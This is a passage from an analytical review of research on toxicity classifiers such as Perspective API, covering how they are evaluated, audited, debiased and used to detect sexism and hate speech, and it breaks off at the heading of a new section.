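The r/Incels model was the least toxic of the three by the first summary but the most toxic by the second. Both can be true. Suppose two models each complete 100 prompts 25 times, and every completion scores either 0.1 (not toxic) or 0.9 (toxic). Model A's completions are all toxic for 12 prompts and never toxic for the rest. Model B generates three toxic completions for each of 75 prompts and none for the rest. Then 12% of A's completions are toxic, compared with 9% of B's. But the highest score for each prompt averages about 0.20 for A and 0.70 for B, because B has at least one toxic completion for most prompts.

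The published figures suggest that something similar happened here. If the r/Incels model's toxic completions had been spread randomly over the prompts, about 96% of prompts would have had at least one. The average highest score would then have been at least 0.48, but it was 0.35. (The paper gives 0.32 elsewhere, which doesn't change the order.) The model's toxic completions must therefore have been concentrated on some of the prompts. Both measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. A company worried about rare toxic completions might prefer the average highest score, while someone estimating how often users will see toxic text would want the share of completions that are toxic.

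The word list ranked the models in the order that the qualitative research had suggested. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that toxicity classifiers are inadequate for measuring misogyny and that a list made by experts shows promise. The first conclusion is a little too strong for these results, because the share of completions scoring above 0.5 also ranked r/Incels above r/ForeverAlone. With only two fine-tuned models to compare, even a random measure would get their order right half the time.

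The list also had some advantages. Farrell and colleagues built it to study the manosphere on Reddit, and it includes that subculture's slang, so it may partly have been picking up incel vocabulary. Some of its nine categories are not specifically about women. Words in the racism category appeared in 1.2% of the r/Incels model's completions and 0.5% of the r/ForeverAlone model's, which contributed to the overall gap. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had dropped that category, and the ones for homophobia and physical violence, because many of the words were too general. Suzor, whose research supplied the expected answer, also co-wrote the paper.

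Snoswell and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and had not yet analysed the completions by reading them. They used Detoxify instead of Perspective, whose free quota of one query per second would have made the tests take months. The two classifiers' toxicity scores correlated at 0.86 on RealToxicityPrompts, so Detoxify is a reasonable substitute for that score, but their identity-attack scores correlated at only 0.56. The study shows that the choice of summary can reverse a ranking, but it is weaker evidence about how well Perspective would have done.

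### Where scores matched human raters

Toxicity scores can agree very well with people about whether a text is offensive. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, showed models artificial images of people at work that differed only in features such as race, gender and body type. They collected over 57 million responses, too many to read, and scored them with Perspective.

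To check the scores, three of the researchers labelled 50 responses to a request for five keywords about a person's personality. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.88. Kappa was still 0.88 when they added Perspective as a fourth rater, with a threshold of 0.3, so Perspective agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

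They chose the threshold using the same 50 responses, which probably made the result look better than it was. They also sampled equally from five score bands, so the set contained more clear cases at the extremes than a random sample would. In a second set of 50, in which the model explicitly described someone as Black, the three human raters had a kappa of 0.86, but adding Perspective lowered it to 0.72. Since half the pairs among four raters include Perspective, its agreement with a typical human rater was probably only about 0.58. One of its false positives described a Black woman in police uniform with a gun in her holster.

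This check supports using the scores to find offensive descriptions, at least for short, blunt text like these keywords. The raters judged whether the responses were toxic or offensive, not whether they were sexist. Howard and colleagues measured stereotypes and words about competence separately. Most of the models got their highest scores on Perspective's experimental flirtation measure for images of young, thin or tattooed women, a difference that may be closer to sexism.

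A model can also get a low toxicity score by refusing to answer. GPT-4o scored lower than most of the open models, but it refused to give keywords for 4–6% of images of obese people, about five times its rate for the other groups in that comparison. Refusing may be better than insulting someone, but it is still unequal treatment, and it would appear as an improvement in an average toxicity score.

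### One tool as filter and examiner

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how each used Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers or human labels | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text before training language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, or 58%, researchers used Perspective to measure toxicity instead of testing the tool itself. Their main worry is that developers use a classifier to score a large collection of text, remove whatever scores above a threshold, train a language model on the rest, and then check the model's outputs with the same classifier. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering with Perspective.

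In an invented example, a collection contains 1,000 sexist texts, 600 rude and 400 polite. The filter removes 500 of the rude texts and 20 of the polite ones, so the model trains on about half as much sexism as before, but the polite share rises from 40% to 79%. If the developer then runs the same classifier on the remaining text with the same threshold, it will flag nothing, because the filter has already removed everything above that threshold. The model's own outputs are new text and can still score high, but if the model has mainly learned polite sexism, scoring them is unlikely to reveal it.

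The filter also removes harmless text. If African American English makes up 10% of the harmless text, and the filter wrongly drops 20% of it and 4% of the rest, the dialect's share falls to about 8.5%. The loss is concentrated on the expressions that the classifier misclassifies, so some of them may almost disappear from the training data even though the overall share falls only slightly. Hartmann and colleagues, citing *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), argue that such filtering leaves models worse at understanding the communities concerned and at producing their language. A toxicity test can't detect this damage, because a model can handle a dialect badly without producing toxic text.

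In other cases, researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train classifiers, or methods for steering a language model away from toxic text, and then used Perspective to evaluate the results. A system trained this way could score better by reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

The argument is convincing, but Hartmann and colleagues don't measure how large the effect is. They put each paper in a single category, so their counts can't show how many models used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. A lower toxicity score after filtering can also reflect a real improvement, since a chatbot that insults users less often is better for most purposes. To find out what else changed, developers need a test that doesn't depend on the filter, such as human labels for sexism or a measure of how well the model handles each dialect.

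### Scores that change with the version

Comparisons between language models also depend on when they were scored, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, leaving 49% fewer toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of tests.

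A developer who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could therefore mistake a change in Perspective for progress in safety. This is less of a problem for studies of communities if researchers score all the posts at about the same time, even posts written years apart. The problem would return if they later added new posts without rescoring the old ones.

Hartmann and colleagues released 5.9 million toxicity scores, all of which they collected between May and August 2026, recording the time of each query. This partly avoids the problem of comparing scores from different versions of a classifier, but the release can't show how earlier versions would have scored the same texts. It contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

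The 77 datasets include EDOS, a collection of 20,000 English texts from a 2023 competition in detecting sexism. Researchers can match its human labels with the released scores to calculate an AUC or a correlation between toxicity and sexism. None of the studies of single messages had reported either figure.

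## Audits of deployed moderation systems

Companies that sell moderation services seldom reveal much about their models or training data, but an outsider can still run labelled texts through a service and compare its error rates for different groups. Researchers call this a black-box audit. Röttger and colleagues audited Perspective and SiftNinja with sentences they wrote themselves. Other auditors mostly use real posts and comments, which are closer to what a site receives.

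### What an outsider can measure

An auditor must choose which of a service's categories count as a flag and what threshold to apply, and either choice can change the result. The audit also needs enough texts about each group. Sabadin and colleagues calculate sample sizes for comparing languages, and the same calculation works for comparing groups. If a system gets 10% of texts wrong for most groups, about 200 texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. Harmless and hateful texts each require a sample of this size.

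A careful audit establishes how a service treated a set of texts on particular dates. It can also uncover behavior the company didn't document. A 2023 study by Talas and Hutchings, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so abuse after that point didn't affect the score.

An auditor can't tell from the scores alone why a service makes its errors or what a platform does with a misclassified post. A false positive can silence a writer if the site deletes flagged posts, but have little effect if the site only stops recommending them.

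### Drag queens and white nationalists

One of the best-known audits, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), compared people instead of labelled texts. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Perspective scored a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute this to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that drag queens trade partly to practise coping with real hostility.

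The accounts differed in topics, audiences and how often the writers swore, as well as in their owners' identities, so the comparison can't show that Perspective penalised anyone for being gay or a drag queen. An account's average score is also not an error rate, since some readers might well find a drag queen's insults rude and a white nationalist's measured prose civil.

Whatever the reason for the scores, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats them as a sign of hate. A platform that reviewed these accounts from highest to lowest toxicity score would reach some of the drag queens before some of the white nationalists.

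### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* reports a much larger audit, with about five million queries. In 2024 the researchers tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They ran the main tests in March and April and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results.

The audit used four English datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short posts with more explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen also covers implicit hate, but a language model generated much of its text. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the percentage of toxic or hateful texts that it missed.

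| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33% on ToxiGen is unusually low for the implicit datasets and is probably a mistake. The paper also reports that OpenAI had an accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen, where half the texts are hateful. Since OpenAI flagged 6% of the harmless texts, that accuracy implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

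Some of the missed hate is due to the threshold, which was apparently 0.5. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts but had an AUC of 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful text above a harmless one. It also flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, so its threshold could have been much lower. Microsoft's AUC was only 0.67, so changing its threshold would have helped much less.

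Perspective's good result on Civil Comments is weak evidence about other sites. Jigsaw published that dataset, and for the overall comparison the auditors kept only comments on which all the annotators agreed. Comments that divide readers would probably produce more errors. A later review by Hartmann and colleagues cites a much harder test, which used tweets by members of the US Congress that people had coded for political incivility. Perspective's F1 on those tweets was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

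### Results for women and for gay and trans people

The audit compares groups by pinned AUC, a measure that Borkan and colleagues later criticised because it changes with the share of toxic texts. The auditors reduced this problem by balancing toxic and harmless texts within each group. Each cell below gives the figure for texts about women first, then for texts about LGBTQIA+ people.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
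|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Google | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| OpenAI | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Perspective | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.73 |

*Lost in Moderation* overstates its results when it concludes that texts about women consistently received the most accurate moderation. Women had the highest figure of any group in only five of the fifteen combinations of service and dataset, and in none on HateXplain. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's figure was lower for women than for any other group. ToxiGen had only 202 texts about women, so chance could easily move a figure for women there by about five points.

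None of the labels is for sexism, so Perspective's score of 0.94 on Civil Comments shows only that it was good at distinguishing toxic comments about women from harmless ones.

Services were generally worse on texts about LGBTQIA+ people in Civil Comments and ToxiGen, where Microsoft did no better than chance. In HateXplain, however, three services did better on texts about LGBTQIA+ people than on texts about women. The audit doesn't report separate accuracy figures for texts about gay and trans people, but it found that words such as "gay", "queer" and "trans" contributed to false positives.

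Google's service had the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although 200 of them were harmless. Its highest false positive rate was 99%. It also did very badly on texts about disability.

This may have more to do with Google's categories than with prejudice in the model. The service scores texts for topics as well as abuse, and the audit lists "Religion & belief" and "Health" among the service's categories. The researchers took the highest score among the categories they judged relevant. If they included these two, harmless texts about Judaism or disability would often count as hate because of their topic. A site that used every category in the same way would also have this problem, but one that used only the toxicity and insult scores might not.

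### Which words cause the errors

To find out what the services reacted to, the auditors used SHAP, a method that hides words from a text and measures how the score changes. Because a word's effect can depend on the others, SHAP averages its effect over the different orders in which the words could appear. Suppose a service gives the following scores to an invented two-word text:

| Visible words | Score |
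|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "proudly" | 0.05 |
| "gay" | 0.50 |
| "proudly gay" | 0.40 |

Revealing "gay" first adds 0.40 to the score, and revealing it second adds 0.35, so its contribution is the average, 0.375. The contribution of "proudly" is −0.075. Together they add up to the full rise of 0.30. Longer texts have far more combinations of words, and this part of the audit took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and for Microsoft.

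Words that name groups of people often made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" made hateful texts more likely to pass. These findings show which words affected the score, but not how they came to affect it.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Counter-speech made up 6–9% of each service's false positives, and reclaimed slurs made up to 10%. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives but 27% of Microsoft's. Implicit hate made up 19–28% of the false negatives.

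These percentages show what share of the errors each kind of text accounts for, not how often the services misclassify it. If a dataset contained ten examples of counter-speech and a service flagged all ten, counter-speech could still be a tiny share of its false positives. HateCheck gives better evidence of the error rate for counter-speech because it has a known number of counter-speech cases, most of which Perspective wrongly flagged in 2020.

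Some of the supposed errors may be correct decisions. The researchers thought 13% of Perspective's false positives in the sample were hateful, and they were unsure about another 11%. They also judged 7–12% of each service's false negatives to be harmless. Their agreement with one another was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6.

### An impossible count and a slang dataset

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test of hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. It seemed to find that Perspective failed badly on texts about gay people. The paper reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the harmless texts called gay people awesome and said the writer was glad to be gay.

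The counts add up to 595 texts, so they cannot be right for either of the study's main datasets. The original dataset was designed to have at most 324 texts about each group, and the replication's larger one at most 486. After refusals were removed, the larger one had only 314 about gay people. Perspective's overall precision and recall also imply about 950 false positives in the whole original dataset, so for the counts to be right, one group out of 34 would have to account for more than half of them.

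Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they analysed the original study's results. A different threshold could raise the number of false alarms but couldn't add texts to a dataset, so a counting mistake or a mix-up between datasets seems more likely. The figures therefore shouldn't count as evidence that Perspective had become this bad at handling the word "gay".

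The replication's tests of deliberate evasion are more useful. The researchers made small spelling changes to 120 hateful texts that the detectors had previously caught. About 77% of the attempts succeeded against Perspective and 71% against OpenAI's newer moderation model. The researchers also checked altered texts by hand in groups of ten, and most were still as hateful as before. Audits that use ordinary text can therefore underestimate how much abuse gets through when people try to evade a filter.

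*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence about language used by queer people themselves, though it does not test a platform's live system. The researchers collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, mainly from Reddit but also from subtitles and podcasts. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data flagged 7.8% of the sentences. This classifier was part of the filter for Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. A version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%.

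Reclaimed slurs tended to get the highest scores, but some terms from drag culture, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", scored as high. The collection also includes "cunty", a compliment that often praises someone's femininity but comes from an insult to women. A classifier that recognizes only the insulting sense could label such praise as misogyny.

Without a comparison set of other harmless slang, the rates don't show how much worse the classifiers were on queer slang. The collection also leaves out harmful sentences, so a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect result. One researcher labelled most of the sentences. Volunteers later checked about 12% of the full collection and agreed moderately well with that researcher about which sentences were harmful.

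### False positives without offensive words

General-purpose language models may rely less on individual words, but they also flag harmless comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o comments that people had labelled harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term.

Offensive words may still have made a large difference. The three datasets contained 12,107 harmless comments with offensive terms and 65,681 without them. If each group supplied half of the false positives, a comment with an offensive term was about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But matching offensive words can't explain the other half. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, classified "Yes you are." as toxic when given the comment on its own.

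Wang and colleagues suspected that models fill in the missing context with a hostile one. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 to imagine who had written each short comment and in what situation. They then calculated, for each topic:

Amplification = (share of scenarios closer to the topic than the comment was) − (share further from it)

For wrongly flagged comments, all three models' scenarios moved towards women more than towards men. It is unclear how much this has to do with sexism, because the woman in a scenario can be the speaker, the target or a bystander. The researchers also compared these scenarios with ones for comments the models had correctly passed. Of the topics drawn from the scenarios, debate, conspiracy and politics stood out most in the wrongly flagged comments.

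An imagined scenario may not have caused the original decision, so the researchers put short introductions before the comments to set a topic. They found that these could change the false positive rate, which is better evidence that assumed context matters. An audit of a language model therefore tests the model together with its instructions, and a site with different instructions could get different errors.

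Audit results don't carry over well from one provider to another. Fasching and Lelkes found that identical sentences could get very different scores from Mistral, OpenAI and Perspective. A site that switches provider therefore needs a new audit, even if both services use the same category names.

### Errors in different languages

*Toxic Bias: Perspective API Misreads German as More Toxic* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the API overestimates the toxicity of German text. A site that uses one threshold for several languages would therefore flag German comments more readily than equally rude English ones. Separate thresholds would solve the problem only if the bias raised all German scores by about the same amount. For example, if it added 0.1 to every score, a threshold of 0.8 for German would match one of 0.7 for English.

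The opposite error can be worse in languages a model knows less well. Sabadin and colleagues report these results on HateCheck and its versions in other languages for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models, made by Alibaba:

| Language | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| German | 31% | 16% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |

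The model was close to chance at distinguishing hateful from harmless text in the version of Hindi tested, so it missed most of the implicit hate. Comparing only false positives would wrongly suggest that Hindi speakers got the best treatment.

The gap in missed hate is far too large to be due to chance. If the true error rate were 10% in all ten languages, with 100 texts in each, chance alone would separate the best and worst measured rates by only about nine points. But Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and the harmless texts were deliberately difficult, so the percentages probably don't match what a site would see on ordinary posts.

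### Why audits find larger gaps than swapped sentences

Some audits find large differences between groups in how often services flag harmless text. Wang and Song found small ones when they changed only the group named in HateCheck's sentences. Part of the reason is that they tested language models from 2026, while *Lost in Moderation* tested services from 2024. But the two methods would often disagree even on the same system, because real texts about different groups contain different proportions of difficult cases. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

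| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, as a share of harmless posts | 2% | 20% |
| Flagged, of those difficult posts | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged, of other harmless posts | 4% | 4% |
| Flagged, of all harmless posts | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The classifier treats each kind of post the same way for both groups. A test that swapped the groups' names would find no bias, but harmless posts about group B would be about three times as likely to be flagged as those about the other group. People in group B would have good reason to complain, but removing the effect of the group's name would not help them. The site would need a classifier that could recognise counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

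Real comments also tend to be angrier than test sentences. Suppose a group's name adds 0.1 to every score and comments are flagged at 0.5. A mild sentence that normally scores 0.1 rises to 0.2 and still passes, but an angry, harmless comment that normally scores 0.45 rises to 0.55 and is flagged. A test with mild sentences could therefore show almost no extra flags even when the bias affects many real comments.

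*Lost in Moderation* includes a swap test of the same five services, which helps separate these explanations. Swaps such as "man" to "woman" changed scores fairly little. Words for gay people raised scores by 0.24 on average, enough to push many otherwise acceptable sentences over a threshold. Google's service didn't show the large bias against Muslims that the researchers expected from its false positives on ordinary text. They suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have caused those false positives.

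The swap test has a weakness in its comparison for trans people, which pairs "trans" with "straight". A trans person can be straight, so "cisgender" would have been the proper counterpart. This mismatch between gender identity and sexual orientation could make the measured effect too large or too small.

### From a score to a person's post

To learn how classifier errors affect users, researchers need to know which service a platform uses, what score threshold it sets and what its moderators do with flagged posts. *Lost in Moderation* reports that nobody has systematically studied how often platforms use each commercial service. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from very large platforms. Jigsaw's parent company must provide this access for its large platforms, but Jigsaw has no such obligation for Perspective.

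The audit cites a 2024 study by Heung and colleagues in which disabled people who post online described wrongful removals of content about disability. Some responded by censoring themselves or using the platforms less. Error rates don't measure this harm, because a post that someone decides not to write never reaches the classifier.

Missed abuse can have far more serious consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2018 assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, and Amnesty International's 2023 report that Meta failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both reports concern whole moderation systems, including staffing and decisions about which posts to promote, so they can't show how much of the harm came from a classifier's mistakes.

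## Experiments in reducing bias and detecting sexism directly

Some researchers have tried to repair these classifiers by keeping the existing labels and changing how a model learns from them, so that an identity term alone no longer raises the score. Others have collected new labels for sexism and trained a model on those.

### Swapping gendered words

A classifier that learns from sexist tweets can come to treat any mention of women as a warning sign. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, give the example of "You are a good woman", which such a model called sexist. They trained neural networks on about 18,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected and labelled, then tested them on 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. They tried three remedies:

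- Gender swapping adds copies of the training tweets with male and female words exchanged and the labels unchanged.
- Debiased word vectors change the numbers that represent each word, using a published set with gender stereotypes removed.
- Pre-training on abuse means that the model first learns from 60,000 tweets in the Founta dataset, then from the sexist tweets.

The table shows results for one type of network. The first gap is how much more often it flagged harmless sentences about women than about men, in percentage points. The second is how much more often it missed abusive sentences about men than about women.

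| Remedy | AUC on ordinary tweets | AUC on test sentences | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 25 | 30 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27 | 27 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4 | 4 |
| Pre-training on abuse | 0.874 | 0.761 | 18 | 24 |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 6 | 8 |

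Swapping almost closed both gaps and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary tweets. But the network with the smallest gaps still classified the test sentences poorly. Its AUC of 0.667 means that a harmless test sentence scored higher than an abusive one a third of the time, so it made many mistakes, about equally often for women and men. Only combining all three remedies made the network good at classifying the test sentences, but that also reduced accuracy on ordinary tweets the most.

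Some of that loss may come from swapping genders. When "Women belong in the kitchen" becomes "Men belong in the kitchen" and keeps the label "sexist", the model learns that gender makes no difference to whether a text is sexist. This is reasonable for "I hate women" but wrong for many stereotypes.

Networks trained only on the Founta tweets had gaps of less than five points without any bias reduction. Park and colleagues credit the dataset's size, balance and careful collection. Another likely reason is that the tweets are labelled for abuse in general, so words for women predict the label less strongly than in a dataset about sexism.

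### A penalty for changing the score

Swapping only gives a model more examples. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, instead changed the loss, adding a penalty whenever the model's output depends on the identity term:

Loss = ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is a training comment and x′ is the same comment with another identity term. g is the log-odds of toxicity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, their model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The log-odds are 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. If the first sentence were a training comment with the label "harmless", and λ were 5, the loss would be:

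| Scores for "gay" and "straight" | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 3.91 | 38.92 | 42.83 |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The second row shows the model's actual scores after training with λ = 5. On short, harmless comments from a real forum, changing the identity term moved the original model's score by 0.140 on average and the penalised model's by 0.002. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed.

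Garg and colleagues compared the penalty with a simpler method called blindness, which replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. The blind model necessarily gave both sentences the same score, 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both.

The penalty helped much less with identity terms that the researchers had left out of training, where the average change in score fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A site using this method therefore needs a fairly complete list of terms, and some identities don't appear as a single term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* gives the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where two words have to change together. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses a language model to write such variants. When prompted to make a comment "not about Muslims",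 the model produced one about yarmulkes, a change that a list of group names would not have suggested.

### When the group changes the meaning

A harder problem is that some paired sentences should get different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. Suppose a model correctly scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and the first is a training comment labelled "toxic". The ordinary loss is only 0.11, but with λ = 5 the penalty for scoring the two differently is 21.97. Changing both scores to 0.5 would reduce the total loss from 22.08 to 0.69, even though a score of 0.5 leaves it uncertain whether the first sentence is toxic.

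The model could also avoid the penalty by scoring both sentences 0.9. But it would then have to base the high score on the words "That's so", and training on harmless comments such as "That's so kind" discourages this.

Garg and colleagues found that, among toxic comments with identity terms, the penalised model missed 83 that the original had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 losses depended on the group named, which leaves 56 with some other cause. The original model had probably caught some of these 56 only because identity terms raised its scores.

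They also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where changing the group should rarely matter. Scores for toxic comments still became almost independent of the group. The model had learned nearly identical representations for the different identity terms, so it could no longer tell them apart in an insult.

Whether a sentence is sexist often depends on the group it names. "You throw like a girl" insults the listener by implying that girls throw badly, while "You throw like a boy" has no settled meaning. A model that has to score the two alike can't use the word "girl", which makes the first one sexist. Penalties for scoring such pairs differently are suited to reducing false positives on harmless sentences. A developer who also wants to detect stereotypes would need someone to identify the sentences whose meaning depends on the group, so that they can be exempted from the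 penalty.

### Newer repairs

In the 2026 experiment on Jigsaw's public comments, Surana also tested group DRO, a training method that keeps giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. At a threshold of 0.5, the original model's error rate was 3.6 points higher for comments mentioning women than for comments mentioning no group. The gap was 3.8 points with group DRO, 4.1 with extra weight for rarer groups, and 4.7 with a separate threshold for each group. These differences amount to a handful of the 566 comments about women in the test, so none of the three methods appears to have helped women noticeably.

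Leaving uncertain cases to people worked better. When the original model withheld a decision on the 20% of comments it was least confident about, the gap for women fell to 1.1 points, and at 30% it almost disappeared. A site would need enough moderators to read those comments. The same approach left a gap of 11 points for comments about white people, because the model misclassified many of them with high confidence. It also failed for the model trained with group DRO, whose confidence had become a poor predictor of whether its decisions were correct.

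*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared several debiasing methods on Jigsaw comments. The methods reduced gender bias in 46% of cases and racial bias in 50%.

None of these experiments measured how well a classifier finds polite sexism, because they all took the existing labels as correct.

### Misogyny detectors and the word "woman"

Classifiers trained to detect misogyny rather than toxicity can still be biased by words that refer to women. *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini, 2019) describes a detector trained on 4,000 tweets from a misogyny-identification competition, 45% of them misogynous. The detector was 72% accurate, two percentage points above the competition's winner, but it over-flagged harmless sentences containing "woman" and its synonyms.

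The researchers tested it on 1,464 short sentences and then tried Dixon and colleagues' method of balancing the training data, using extra tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection. The best version roughly halved the differences between terms in false positive rates and reduced the differences in false negative rates by 40%. Adding the same number of random tweets reduced the false positive differences by 30% but increased the false negative differences by 30%.

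But the actual false negative rates went up, so the balanced detector missed more misogyny. Nozza and colleagues attributed this to having added only harmless examples. The detector's AUC rose only from 0.634 to 0.644 on the test sentences, and fell from 0.717 to 0.700 on real tweets. It flagged text about women less often, but was not much better at distinguishing misogyny from harmless text.

One of their harmless templates is "[identity term] should be protected". Many people would consider "women should be protected" harmless, but it is close to an item that Glick and Fiske use to measure benevolent sexism. A detector that flagged it would count as biased in this test but correct in a test for benevolent sexism.

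### SemEval-2023 Task 10

For the largest competition on sexism in English, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) tried to settle such questions in advance with a detailed codebook. They built the competition's dataset, EDOS, from 10,000 Reddit comments and 10,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They define sexism as explicit or implicit abuse of women based on their gender.

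The 19 annotators were all women living in the United Kingdom who had passed a test with 200 texts. Three of them labelled each text. Experts, also mostly or entirely women on the project, settled any disagreement about whether a text was sexist. The annotators had to apply the codebook, whatever their own opinions.

Competitors had to predict labels at three levels. The table shows macro F1 for the best entry and for the organisers' own best model.

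| Level | Number of classes | Best entry | Organisers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 2 | 0.875 | 0.824 |
| Category of sexism | 4 | 0.733 | 0.593 |
| Specific type | 11 | 0.561 | 0.317 |

The score of 0.875 hides large differences between kinds of sexism. All ten of the best systems made the same mistake on 162 of the 4,000 test texts, and about 100 of these were sexist texts that they all passed. Dividing the misses by the number of texts in each category gives these approximate rates:

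| Category | Sexist texts in the test | Missed by all ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and incitement | 89 | 10% |
| Derogation (open insults and attacks) | 454 | 7% |
| Animosity (stereotypes, casual slurs, backhanded compliments) | 333 | 12% |
| Prejudiced discussion (denying or justifying discrimination) | 94 | 17% |

Kirk and colleagues emphasise animosity because it accounted for the most misses. But prejudiced discussion had the highest miss rate, which makes sense because a writer can defend discrimination in the language of ordinary argument. The miss rate for animosity probably understates how hard subtle cases are to detect, since over half of that category is casual slurs such as "Stop being such a little bitch". The test had only 18 backhanded compliments, too few to show much about benevolent sexism.

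Two of the researchers reread 100 of the shared mistakes and decided that 24 were annotator errors. The systems' real errors included missing jokes about women drivers and a remark that even women can do science. The systems also wrongly flagged a woman's angry complaint about how men treat women, so training on sexism labels had not solved the problem of counter-speech.

Hartmann and colleagues' released scores could be used to calculate how toxicity relates to sexism in EDOS, but the correlation could be quite different from the one on Reddit or Gab as a whole. Kirk and colleagues used Perspective to choose 70% of the texts, and they picked 1,000 from each platform because Perspective's toxicity score differed from a sexism classifier's score by at least 0.8.

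### The EXIST competitions

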